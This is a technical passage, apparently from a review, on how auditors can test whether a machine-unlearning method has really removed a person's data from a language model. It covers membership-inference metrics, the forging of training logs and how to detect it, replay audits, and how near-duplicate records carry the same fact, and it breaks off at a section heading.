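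Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used this comparison to decide what a model has memorised. They measured how a model's predictions of a document change when it is left out of training. This screens out stock phrases and templates, which a model would learn anyway. Suppose models complete a software licence correctly 95% of the time if they trained on one particular copy, and 94% of the time if they did not, because many other copies exist. The same models complete a woman's phone number 40% of the time if they trained on her emails, and never otherwise. Her emails raise the completion rate by 40 percentage points and the copy of the licence raises it by one, although a test that looked only at outputs would rank the licence as the bigger leak. After the emails and that copy are deleted, the rate should fall to 0% for the phone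 number but only to 94% for the licence.

### Forget quality and privacy leakage

The benchmark *TOFU* (2024) has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train one model on all of them, make it unlearn some of the authors, and compare it with a reference model trained on the rest. For each deleted question they compute a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased correct answer

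The probabilities are averages per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If a model gives the wrong answers a probability of 0.1 and the correct one 0.5, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.2. A model that knows nothing about the author should have a ratio near 1.

The researchers then compare the two models' sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test compares the share of ratios below it in the two sets, then takes the largest difference. The benchmark's score, called forget quality, is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference between the models. *TULIP* (2026) uses the same score to check whether a model has unlearned a sales contract between two companies.

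A high p-value can also mean that there were too few questions. Deleting two authors gives 40 questions, and the two distributions can differ by about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 5%. With 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points. A model can also pass because it has learned nothing. *TOFU* was designed to give a random model a high p-value on the deleted questions, since that model has as little information about those authors as a reference model does. Researchers therefore report forget quality together with a score for the model's other abilities. Yoon and colleagues add that several later papers use the benchmark's questions but drop the reference model, so they run an output test instead of an influence test.

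Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Their privacy-leakage score starts from a membership inference test that looks at the least probable tokens in a text, because a model that has trained on a text finds even its odd words less surprising. The test compares deleted articles with similar articles that the model never saw. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted article surprises the model more than a randomly chosen unseen one. It should be about 0.5 if the model treats both groups alike. The score is

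(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the reference model) / AUC of the reference model

For the news articles, the reference model's AUC was 0.47. The original model's was close to 0, which gives a score of about −100%. A strongly positive score means that the deleted articles have become abnormally surprising, which also gives away that the model once trained on them. The table shows some of the results for news, where the first two columns and the last measure overlap with the true text or answer:

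| | Continues deleted articles | Answers questions on deleted articles | Privacy leakage | Answers questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
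| NPO with training on retained articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

The model in the fourth row scores close to the reference model on questions about deleted articles (31.0 against 33.1), so an auditor who compared only those answers might approve it. But its privacy leakage of 108.1% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, which means the deleted articles can be identified almost perfectly. Plain gradient ascent comes closest to zero leakage among the methods tested on news, but only because the model can no longer answer anything.

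### When the result depends on the chosen answer

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, object that forget quality depends on the fixed answers used to compute it. They report it as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0. In one experiment, gradient ascent improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still gave deleted answers word for word. When they computed the score from the original wording of the correct answers instead of a paraphrase, it was −31.05.

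This example is less damaging than it looks, because a score of −5.03 still means a p-value of about 0.00001, and no careful auditor would pass the model. It mainly shows that an improved score can mislead. Another of their results is more serious. When they used a method called inverted hinge loss to delete a tenth of the authors, the model came close to the best possible forget quality and kept its general abilities. But when they asked it about the profession of a deleted author's father, it typically just repeated the word "the".

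Their alternative, called FADE, compares whole distributions of replies. They draw 100 replies to each question from each model and compute how probable both models find them:

FADE = average of log(P_R / P_U) over the reference model's replies + average of log(P_U / P_R) over the unlearned model's replies

P_R and P_U are the probabilities that the reference model and the unlearned model give to a reply. If the models are identical, FADE is 0. Reference models trained with different random seeds also differ a little, so the realistic target is the FADE between them.

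When asked about the father, one reference model gave the reply "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30% and another about 0.2%, but the reference models largely agreed on a group of plausible guesses. Of the five unlearned models, the closest to the reference models gave that reply a probability below one in a million. No method brought FADE down to the level between reference models, and gradient ascent moved further away the longer it ran.

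Like the definition of approximate unlearning, FADE penalises a polite refusal where a reference model would guess. It also still needs a reference model.

### One record at a time

These scores combine many records, so they can look good while some people remain exposed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) compare two kinds of membership test in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. A population test applies one rule to every record, for example that a loss below 2 means the model trained on it. But some texts are easier to predict than others whether or not the model trained on them, so a per-record test builds a separate rule for each record.

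To test one email, the auditor trains many models with it and makes each of them unlearn it, then trains many reference models without it. The auditor records the email's loss in every model and fits a bell curve to each group. Suppose the losses average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3 after unlearning, and 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the reference models. If the audited model's loss is 3.5, the first curve is about 14 times as high as the second at that point. An auditor who started with even odds should then be about 93% confident that the model once trained on the email. The test detects the email here because unlearning raised its loss above the level expected in a reference model.

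Hayes and colleagues ran this test on 10,240 unlearned image classifiers. Against the two strongest unlearning methods, a population test was right less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The per-record test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large.

They also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 planted ones. Of the planted ones, 100 contained invented personal data, such as a named woman's salary, 100 were random strings, and 100 were false answers. For the personal data and the false answers, the per-record test stayed at least 80% accurate throughout unlearning. The random strings were hardest to detect after two rounds of unlearning, then became easier to detect as their losses rose too far.

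The ideal stopping point therefore differs from record to record. Hayes and colleagues tried leaving each string out of further unlearning once its loss reached the level of the reference models. Many of these strings' losses kept rising anyway, because unlearning the remaining strings affected them too. The test was still over 75% accurate.

The researchers made 100 classifiers unlearn the same image, varying only the order of the data. The test was wrong for ten of them, classifying the image as never used. The result for one record in one model can therefore depend on chance.

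A result can also become out of date. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) argues that a record safe from membership inference today may become detectable after other people have their records deleted. It concludes that auditors should not rely on membership inference to measure how well a model has unlearned a record.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that the per-record test mixes two questions. Their leakage test checks whether an outsider who has only the unlearned model can tell a deleted record from one that was never used. For the never-used records, it uses models that have also been through unlearning but were never trained on the record. Their efficacy test checks whether the unlearned model responds to the deleted record as a model trained without it would.

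The leakage and efficacy tests can give very different results. One method removes the smallest weights of an image classifier and then trains the rest on retained data. On this method, the leakage test was right only 54.4% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the efficacy test. The method hid which records the company had deleted, but it didn't reproduce the model the company would have had if it had never used them. An auditor who ran only the leakage test would have wrongly concluded that the method had removed the records' influence.

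The result also depends on which records the auditor picks. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the leakage test detected 7% of randomly chosen images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Naderloui and colleagues then deleted the images that the model had memorised most strongly, along with less memorised ones, and the test detected 22.75% of the strongly memorised images. In two small language models, it detected up to 54% of short text sequences. An audit of random records therefore gives little information about the people most at risk.

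### From a detection rate to ε

An auditor can turn such a result into a limit on what the company may claim. Suppose a test catches 20% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of records in reference models that never used them. In the definition of (ε, δ)-approximate unlearning, let S be the set of models in which the test flags the record. Then Pr[U ∈ S] is 0.20 and Pr[R ∈ S] is 0.01. If δ is small enough to ignore, the definition requires

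0.20 ≤ e^ε · 0.01

so e^ε must be at least 20, and ε at least ln 20, or about 3.0. A company that claimed ε = 1 would be wrong, because no test could then catch more than 2.7% of deleted records at this false-alarm rate.

In Naderloui and colleagues' leakage test, the detection rate after gradient ascent was at least 20% on two image collections. This test compares two groups of models that have both been through unlearning. If each group is within ε of the reference models, the groups are within 2ε of each other, so the result implies an ε of at least 1.5 relative to retraining. For the method that removes small weights, the efficacy test compared unlearned models directly with reference models. Its detection rate was 23.3%, which implies an ε of at least 3.1.

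The limit also needs a margin for sampling error. With 250 records in the comparison group, a rate of 1% means two or three false alarms. If the true rate were 2.5%, the 20% would imply an ε of only ln 8, or about 2.1.

Even when ε is high, an outsider may be unable to pick out deleted records with confidence. If there are 100 never-used records for every deleted one, the test flags on average five never-used records for each deleted record it flags, so only about 17% of the flagged records are deleted. As with recovery tests, failing to identify any deleted records does not show that ε is small.

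### The audit of November 2026

A model can fail a test even if it contains no trace of the deleted records. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found this by testing their reference models first. They used two openly available models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two text collections, ArxivMIA and BookMIA. In each run, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records, including a forget set of 200, and then repeated the fine-tuning on only the other 800. They did this three times with different random seeds.

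Their membership score is a record's loss divided by its loss before fine-tuning. They compared the scores of deleted records with those of records that the benchmark labels as unseen, and computed the AUC. A reference model has trained on neither group, so the AUC should be about 0.5:

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On BookMIA, an auditor who expected an AUC of 0.5 would have concluded that retraining without the records had failed to delete them. The comparison group probably caused the problem. The benchmark's labels indicate whether a text was likely to have been in a model's original training data, not in the fine-tuning data, and the two groups come from different books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison group for Qwen with unused records from the same pool as the deleted ones, the AUC moved from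 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem and did not try it on Llama, so the result supports their explanation only for Qwen.

Checking the models before fine-tuning would not have revealed the fault, because the AUC on BookMIA was then about 0.46. Training on the retained books had presumably made the model better at similar books, including the deleted ones. Lee and colleagues mention in a footnote that such differences can move the reference model's AUC away from 0.5. Their score subtracts that AUC, which corrects for part of the problem. Gulati and Wunder instead discard a comparison if the reference models' average AUC falls outside 0.45 to 0.55.

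If the comparison passes, an unlearned model must meet three criteria:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Membership | AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Targeted shift | The loss on deleted records moves at least 50% as far as it does under retraining, and the loss on retained records moves by no more than 20% of that distance |
| Utility | Perplexity rises by no more than 10% on both retained and held-out texts |

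Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. If retraining raises the loss on the deleted records from 2.0 to 2.4, for example, unlearning must raise it to at least 2.2 and change the loss on the retained records by no more than 0.08. A method passes only if, with each of the three random seeds, the unlearning run finishes without numerical breakdown and the resulting model meets all three criteria.

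The loss on the forget set can move even when nobody deletes anything. Repeating the original fine-tuning with new randomness moved it by less than 1% of the distance that retraining without the forget set did. A routine update on 200 new records moved it by 13% of that distance on ArxivMIA and 6% on BookMIA. An auditor who saw only a small rise in the loss could therefore mistake a routine update for partial deletion.

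The retrained Llama models met every criterion on ArxivMIA, but none of the tested configurations of three approximate methods did. One method combined gradient ascent with training on retained records, and another combined NPO with that training. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on retained records and diverge from them on deleted ones. Gradient ascent moved the loss too little when applied gently and damaged the model when applied strongly.

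Some of the damaged models appeared to have forgotten perfectly. Of seven increasingly strong settings of gradient ascent, four gave an average AUC within the accepted range but raised perplexity on retained texts by factors of between about 13 and 49 million. On BookMIA with the repaired comparison group, a strong setting scored 0.501, closer to 0.5 than retraining did, although the model collapsed with two of the three seeds and failed the utility criterion with all three.

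Averages across seeds could also be misleading. One gentler setting met the shift and utility thresholds on average, but only one of its three models met both, and none met the membership criterion.

The findings apply to models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights and to records added in fine-tuning, where the researchers trained small add-ons rather than all the weights. They don't directly cover records from a model's original training data. Retraining took 150 steps, compared with 186 for the original fine-tuning, because there were fewer records, and this may explain part of the difference in loss. Gulati and Wunder call their thresholds engineering tolerances. The 50% threshold is lenient for a claim of removal, because a model can pass after moving only half as far as retraining would move it.

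The membership criterion is also an average. If a test could pick out ten of the 200 deleted records with certainty but could not tell the other 190 from unused records, the AUC would be 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.5 = 0.525. The model would meet the criterion even though ten people remained fully exposed. An auditor would need an additional per-record test to find them.

### When retraining costs too much

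All these tests need reference models. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) objects that a company with such a model would not need unlearning, so in practice it has none. Reference models can also be prohibitively expensive to train. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, cost over $100 million. At that price, 20 reference models, the number they used for PaLM 2, would cost $2 billion. Naderloui and colleagues accept that per-record tests may be impractical for commercial language models.

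Gulati and Wunder reply that an auditor needs to retrain a model to validate the test, not to answer every deletion request. This answer works well for the membership criterion, since the auditor can reuse a sound comparison group for many similar requests. It works less well for the targeted shift, because the auditor must know how far retraining would move the loss on these particular records. Without a new reference model, the auditor would have to estimate that from earlier runs.

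Instead of retraining its large model, a company could train two small ones with its usual procedure, one with the forget set and one without, then apply its unlearning method to the first and compare it with the second. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses a Llama model with 1 billion weights in a related way, to check 12 unlearning metrics on models known to have or lack the target knowledge. If a method fails on a small model, the company has little reason to trust it on a large one, but success may not carry over, because large models can memorise texts that small ones do not.

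The company may also have saved a copy of the model from before it trained on the data. Lee and colleagues started from Llama 2, which Meta released before the BBC published the news articles in their test, so they could be sure that the model had never seen them. However, an old copy also lacks everything the company added later, so a difference between the two models may have nothing to do with the deleted record. To get a proper reference model, the company has to resume training from the old copy and leave out only the forget set. If the data entered in the last 5% of training, this takes about 5% of the computation of a full run. But if a woman's emails are scattered throughout the training data, any copy from before the first one dates from near the start of training, so the company has to repeat almost the whole run.

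Other researchers try to do without a reference model. *SMI* (2026) argues that membership inference is the wrong tool for auditing unlearning, and instead estimates what share of the forget set still looks like training data. But this estimate requires comparing the forget set with data the model has not seen, and the BookMIA result shows that the wrong comparison data can be badly misleading.

In their proposal for auditable unlearning, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) compare the unlearned model with the original by computing how much less probable each text has become. They call a method auditable if this drop separates deleted texts from retained ones, so that the company can show a user that it treated her data differently. If a method leaves too small a drop, they train the model further until each token of a deleted answer is on average about 400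 (e⁶) times less probable than before.

This gives the user evidence that the company did something, but not that it removed her data's influence. A reference model would seldom assign every deleted text a per-token probability 400 times lower, so the extra training can move the model away from the one the company should aim for. The finished system also still drafts its replies with the original model. In effect, it filters its output, using the unlearned model to detect drafts that contain deleted material, then rejecting them and trying again.

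Planted records are a more promising substitute. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the auditor randomly decides which candidate batches of data go into the forget set, runs training and unlearning, and then tries to guess the assignment from the unlearned model. Repeating this many times also takes too much compute for a large model, but an auditor could use the same idea in a single training run. Suppose the auditor invents 200 people, tosses a coin for each, and gives the company only the records of those who get heads. The company trains on these records and later deletes them. The auditor then guesses each toss from the unlearned model. If the deleted records left no trace, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and the auditor would get 120 or more right only about three times in a thousand.

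The coin tosses also solve the problem that Gulati and Wunder found with BookMIA, because the deleted and never-used records come from the same pool and differ only by chance. But the auditor tests both groups on the same unlearned model, as in the leakage test of Naderloui and colleagues. If unlearning wrecks the model or makes it refuse all personal questions, both groups are affected alike and the guesses will be no better than chance. The auditor therefore also has to check the model's other abilities and its answers about people who did not request deletion.

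The auditor must plant the records before training, so this test cannot be used on models that already exist. The company must not know which deletion requests are part of the test, or it could take more care with them. The invented people should appear as often and in as many places as real people do, since a method that removes a single planted page may fail on a phone number quoted in hundreds of emails. Even then, a good result is evidence about the company's method, and the auditor has to infer from it what happened to a real person's record.

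## Whether a finished model can prove that a record was removed

Suppose the company tells the woman that it has retrained its model without her emails, and offers an auditor the new weights and a log of the training run as proof. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither is enough. Different training data can produce the same weights, so the weights alone cannot show which records the company used. The company can also rewrite the log, replacing each batch that contained a deleted record with one that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way.

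### Two batches, one update

For each record in a batch, training software computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It averages the gradients over the batch and moves the weights in the opposite direction. Take a model with a single weight w, where each record is a number x and the loss is (w − x)²/2. The gradient is then w − x. Suppose that w starts at 0 and that the software subtracts half the average gradient:

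| Batch | Gradients | Average gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | −10 and −30 | −20 | 10 |
| 15 and 25 | −15 and −25 | −20 | 10 |

If the company used the first batch and must now delete the 10, it can claim to have used the second. Both batches produce the same new weight, so the rest of the log can stay as it is. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

Matching one weight is easy, but in a language model the averages would have to agree for billions of weights at once, so a forger usually accepts a near match. If the company has a 14 but no 15, the batch of 14 and 25 gives a weight of 9.75 instead of 10. Such differences are smaller in large batches. In a batch of 1,000, replacing the 10 with a 14 changes the average by 0.004 and the new weight by 0.002.

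Thudi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the company draws b records at random, the probability that their average gradient differs from the overall mean by ε or more is at most

σ² / (bε²)

where σ² measures how much the gradients of single records vary. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is at most 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two large batches from the same source therefore usually give nearly the same update, even if they have no record in common.

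From this they derive that, for any tolerance above zero, forgeable datasets exist. But the proof assumes the company can choose the batch size and collect new data without limit. A company that has already trained its model can no longer choose the batch size, so the theorem does not show that it could forge the log of that training run.

### Rewriting a training log

The log Thudi and colleagues have in mind is a proof-of-learning log, which several of them had helped design to settle disputes over who trained a model. It contains checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the batches used between them, and the training settings. To check a step, an auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the step with the logged batch, and measures the distance between the result and the next checkpoint. The auditor has to tolerate a small distance because graphics processors do not always add numbers in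 the same order, which can change the rounding.

A thief who stole only the final weights would have to invent an entire log, which is hard. The company, however, has a genuine log and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted record.

Thudi and colleagues tested how closely a forged step can match the original by training LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They picked steps whose batch contained a certain image, assembled many random batches from the other images, and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the logged weights by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the collection, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. They describe these results as initial and do not claim that the attack would evade every method of checking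 a log.

### Telling forged logs from honest ones

A forged training step with an error of 10⁻⁶ can pass as honest only if honest recomputation is about as inaccurate. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the honest error by repeating training steps ten times on four small models, including a language model with about 658,000 weights. For LeNet on MNIST, it was around 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics card and 10⁻⁷ on a different one. The errors in Thudi and colleagues' forged steps were therefore 10 to 100 times too large.

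Suliman and colleagues then ran the published forging attacks. When they replaced every record in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two of the three number formats they tried, and 100 times in the third, bfloat16.

A deletion request more often concerns one record in a batch, and its removal is easier to forge. Replacing one record out of 100 in bfloat16 gave a forged error one to ten times the honest one. This exception matters because developers commonly train language models in bfloat16. However, a forger has to replace the record every time it was used, and the error varied greatly during training. It was smallest when the model already predicted the record well, because the record's gradient was then close to zero. A good replacement was harder to find early in training, when the model still had most to learn from the record.

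An auditor could also refuse to tolerate any error. With the same hardware and software and the right settings, Suliman and colleagues got exactly the same weights whenever they repeated a step, so any difference would expose a forgery. On a different card, honest logs still had an error of about 10⁻⁶ with these settings. The researchers therefore considered it unrealistic to always demand a perfect match.

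That objection has since weakened. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose developers made every training step reproducible to the last bit, even on ordinary processors and other types of graphics card. An auditor can therefore set the tolerance to zero for a model trained this way, which Thudi and colleagues had assumed was impossible. The drawbacks were that the main matrix calculations ran several times slower than standard ones and that the developers trained the model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable model.

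A forger would then need a batch that gives exactly the same update. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no such batch exists, and an auditor can check them on a real training run. Every checkpoint the researchers sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The researchers also found that small errors grow during training until the final models clearly differ. Baluta, who presented the work in a university talk, suggested that courts could use the test in disputes over copyrighted training data.

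Suliman and colleagues say those conditions cover the known attacks, which choose replacements from the existing training data. They asked whether a forger could do better by inventing records. They proved that in simple, fully connected networks, no two different records give the same gradient, so exact forging is impossible with batches of one. It can be possible with larger batches, and they constructed a false batch of 32 digit images whose update matched the true one to within about 10⁻⁷. But the method does not restrict the invented pixel values to the range an image file allows, and they suspect that finding valid images may be computationally infeasible. Text is probably even harder to adjust, because a forger cannot change a token by a tiny amount.

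Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimated how rare suitable replacements are. If a record consists of d numbers, the volume of possible records whose gradient lies within ε of the target shrinks roughly as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d − r = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is 10⁻²⁰. They conclude that a forger would need very unusual records, which an auditor could detect by comparing the logged batches with normal data.

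These results show that a forger who substitutes real records will usually get too large an error, while invented records tend to look odd. Near-copies are the most likely way to avoid both problems. If a colleague's reply quotes almost all of the woman's email, it may give nearly the same gradient as the original and also look normal. An auditor would have to search the replacement texts for her data as well as check the arithmetic.

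### Fixing the order in advance

Forging depends on the freedom to choose batches after training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) removes that freedom by requiring the company to compute a hash of its dataset and use it to generate both the starting weights and the order of the records. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Deleting the woman's emails would therefore change the hash, and an honest log of the new run would have the remaining records in an entirely different order. The old log with a few batches replaced would not match that order.

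The auditor can check the training order with little computation because a model predicts records unusually well just after training on them. In experiments with GPT-2, this effect was visible at each checkpoint for the records just used in training. Testing 1% of the data in this way and checking the order would together take about 1.3% as much computation as training the model.

The method works best when the declared dataset differs greatly from the true one. Choi and colleagues write that any check that requires much less computation than retraining is nearly certain to miss a difference of only a few records. The company could declare a dataset without the woman's emails, follow the prescribed order, and secretly add her emails to a few batches. The auditor would have to repeat the training steps for those batches to notice.

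### Proof of removal and evidence of influence

Thudi and colleagues show that an auditor cannot use a model's weights alone to certify how it was trained. This does not rule out using statistical tests to detect a record's remaining influence, because their argument concerns which training histories are possible, while such tests assess which are probable.

The earlier toy model, trained on 10, 20 and 30 in random order, can have a final weight of 20 whether or not the company used the 10. This result has a probability of 1/2 without the 10 and 1/6 with it, so it is evidence of removal but not proof. A final weight of 21.25 can occur only if the software used the 10. An auditor who knows the other records and the training procedure can therefore sometimes prove that the company did not remove a record, but no final weight proves that it did.

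Evidence from a real model is rarely that conclusive, but it can be almost as strong. Suppose the company produces a log without the woman's emails, and the model still completes her name with her phone number. If the log is accurate and the number appears nowhere else in the training data, the model must have made a very lucky guess. Far more likely, the log is false or the company overlooked a copy of the number.

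Thudi and colleagues conclude that definitions of approximate unlearning based on weights are wrong. This holds for a definition that requires only that some run without the record could have produced these weights. The (ε, δ) definition instead compares how often each model occurs over many runs. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could choose its batches so that even these frequencies match. But a reference model comes from the same training procedure applied to the retain set, and if that procedure draws batches at random, a company that searches for convenient batches is not following it.

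Statistical tests can also provide evidence about a whole training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that language models remember later training texts better than earlier ones. For more than 40 models that had been through further training, it compared the probability each model gave to texts from its original training data with the order of those texts. In all but six cases, chance would produce such a close match at most about once in 100 million times. An auditor might use the same method to check whether a supposedly retrained model is the old one with minor changes. A model retrained on freshly shuffled data should show no trace of the old order.

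### What an audit of the process would examine

Auditors cannot prove from a model's weights alone how it was trained, so Thudi and colleagues want them to examine how the company trained the model and carried out the unlearning. Such an audit has to establish what data the company used and whether the training run took place as described.

Somebody first has to check that the declared data do not include the woman's emails or copies of them, because repeating every training step perfectly shows only that those data led to the declared weights. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers keep machine-readable records of what their training data contain, how they filtered them, and which data and training run led to each released model. These records also have to go back to the start of training, because a company could otherwise fake a log by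 declaring the old model's weights to be its starting point, as Choi and colleagues point out. A perfect log of fine-tuning is also no help if the underlying model had already learned from the emails.

An auditor can check the training run by repeating a random sample of its steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested this in *ReplayAudit* on the fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights. The company hands over hashes that fix the log's contents before it learns which steps the auditor will choose. The researchers planted three faults in a run of 100 steps, and an audit of ten randomly chosen steps found one of them. The log recorded an update of size zero, but repeating the step gave 0.085. Training had taken 363 seconds, and the audit took 145 even though it stopped as soon as it found the fault. In separate tests on the same type of hardware and software, all 2,100 repeated steps matched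 the originals bit for bit. The settings needed for exact matches slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%.

The chance of catching a hidden record depends on how many steps used it. An auditor who repeats each step with 1% probability would have a 95% chance of catching a company that hid the woman's emails in 300 steps, but only a 1% chance if it hid a single email in one step. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps with unusual losses or update sizes. This helped find steps with a false learning rate, but usually made skipped updates harder to find. One extra email in a large batch would probably not stand out either.

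Cryptography could replace some of this checking. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) considers such proofs feasible today for fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on. *ZK-APEX* (2025) calls them impractical for full retraining. It also warns that a company could choose retained records whose gradients imitate those of the deleted ones, and so obtain a valid proof for a model that still contains the deleted information. To prevent this, the proof would have to cover how the company drew its batches as well as the arithmetic.

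These checks require different access and leave different gaps:

| What the auditor checks | What the auditor needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Training files and records of their sources | Nobody recognised a copy of the emails |
| Training log | Checkpoints, batches, code, random seeds and suitable hardware | A step that the auditor did not repeat is false |
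| Cryptographic proof | The proof and a hash of the dataset | The dataset contains the emails, or the company chose its batches to imitate them |

An auditor needs the training batches and checkpoints to check a training log, which is much more than most auditors get. Gulati and Wunder distinguish between auditors who see only the released model's outputs, those who can compare the model before and after unlearning, and those who can also read its weights and gradients. Even the last group could not check a log with that access alone. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that companies may be reluctant to reveal such logs for commercial reasons. The batches also contain other people's personal data. Choi and colleagues suggest that the company could give the auditor only hashes and keep the full data on a secure computer cluster that both sides trust.

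According to *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), no verification method is yet both accurate and widely applicable, and those that examine the unlearning process need either signals planted before training or detailed records from the company.

### The same problem in differential privacy

Thudi and colleagues compare their conclusion to the reasoning behind differential privacy, which is a property of the procedure that produces a release, not of any single release. Suppose a statistical office publishes a total of 57,000 and says it added noise with ε = 1. It might instead have added a fixed 400 to the true total of 56,600. Either procedure could produce 57,000, so no analysis of that number can show which one the office used. To confirm the claim, an auditor would have to inspect the program and check that the office ran it as written.

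The check must cover how the random numbers were chosen. An office that kept redrawing noise until it liked the total would break the guarantee, even if its program was correct and an honest run could have produced the published figure. A company does much the same thing when it searches for batches that reproduce its old weights.

The two guarantees still require different evidence. A mathematical proof of differential privacy covers every possible dataset, so the auditor can confirm the guarantee without knowing whose records the office used. To confirm that the company retrained without the woman's emails, the auditor has to find out what was in the particular dataset it used.

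## What removing a record does not protect

Suppose an auditor has repeated every training step and confirmed that the company retrained its model without the web page on which a woman gives her home address. The new model may still state the address, because other texts contain it. The deletion may also have exposed her in a new way, because anyone who still has access to the old model can compare the two.

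### When other documents carry the same fact

Suppose five documents in the training data bear on where she lives:

| | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her own web page | Her name and "12 Mill Lane" |
| 2 | An archived copy of that page | The same text |
| 3 | A local news story | She lives above the bakery in Mill Lane |
| 4 | A business directory | The bakery is at 12 Mill Lane |
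| 5 | A club newsletter | She lives in Mill Lane |

She asks the company to delete the first. Suppose that models trained on different parts of this collection would give her correct address this often:

| Documents used in training | Replies with the correct address |
|---|---|
| All five | 80% |
| All except her page | 75% |
| All except the archived copy | 75% |
| Only 3, 4 and 5 | 30% |
| Only 5 | 2.5% |

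Her page has an influence of 5 percentage points while the archived copy is in the data, and 45 points once the copy is removed. In the fourth row, no document links her name to the full address, so the model can produce it only by combining the news story with the directory. In the last row, the data link her only to the street, and if Mill Lane has 40 houses, a random guess at the house number is right one time in 40.

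Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, express this dependence in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let x be the record to be deleted, s a similar record, and M the trained model. Then

I(s; M | x) = I(s; M) − I(s; x; M)

The left side is what s adds when x is already in the data, and the last term is what the two records have in common. If that term is positive, each record matters less when the other is present. The proof assumes this term is positive for similar records, which is reasonable for near-copies.

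The team then tested eight approximate unlearning methods on language models with 1 to 3 billion weights. For each question-and-answer pair they wanted to delete, they also put 50 paraphrases into the training data. After unlearning the original pair, the models could usually still answer the paraphrased questions. They also answered the deleted question better than models trained without the paraphrases.

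Retraining the language models would have taken too much computation, so the evidence about exact removal comes from small image collections. The researchers removed one image from the training data, kept several altered versions of it, and retrained a classifier. An attack that reconstructs training images from the classifier's weights still produced an image closely resembling the one removed. When the researchers also removed five altered versions, the resemblance largely disappeared. On one collection, this reduced the classifier's accuracy by only 0.5% compared with removing the original image alone.

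The usual definition of unlearning takes the retrained model as the standard, so retraining cannot fall short of it, although Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining fails to remove a record's full influence. Under the usual definition, if a model trained without the woman's page gives her address 75% of the time, a correctly unlearned model should too. A model that never gives it has lost something the company was not asked to remove.

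Their conclusion is more persuasive when the similar records are copies. If she had never written her page, nobody could have archived it. In the experiments, the researchers also made the similar records from the originals. A company could apply this reasoning to an archived copy, but it cannot work out which news stories or newsletters people would have written if her page had never existed. The usual definition avoids the problem by leaving every other record as it is.

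One of their experiments does suggest that the methods themselves failed. After unlearning, the models still answered paraphrased questions better than before they had learned the original pairs. The training data contained no paraphrases of those pairs, so no similar record could have supplied the answers. However, the team did not train a reference model on the remaining data, so some of the improvement may come from learning the general style of the answers.

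### What she would have to ask for

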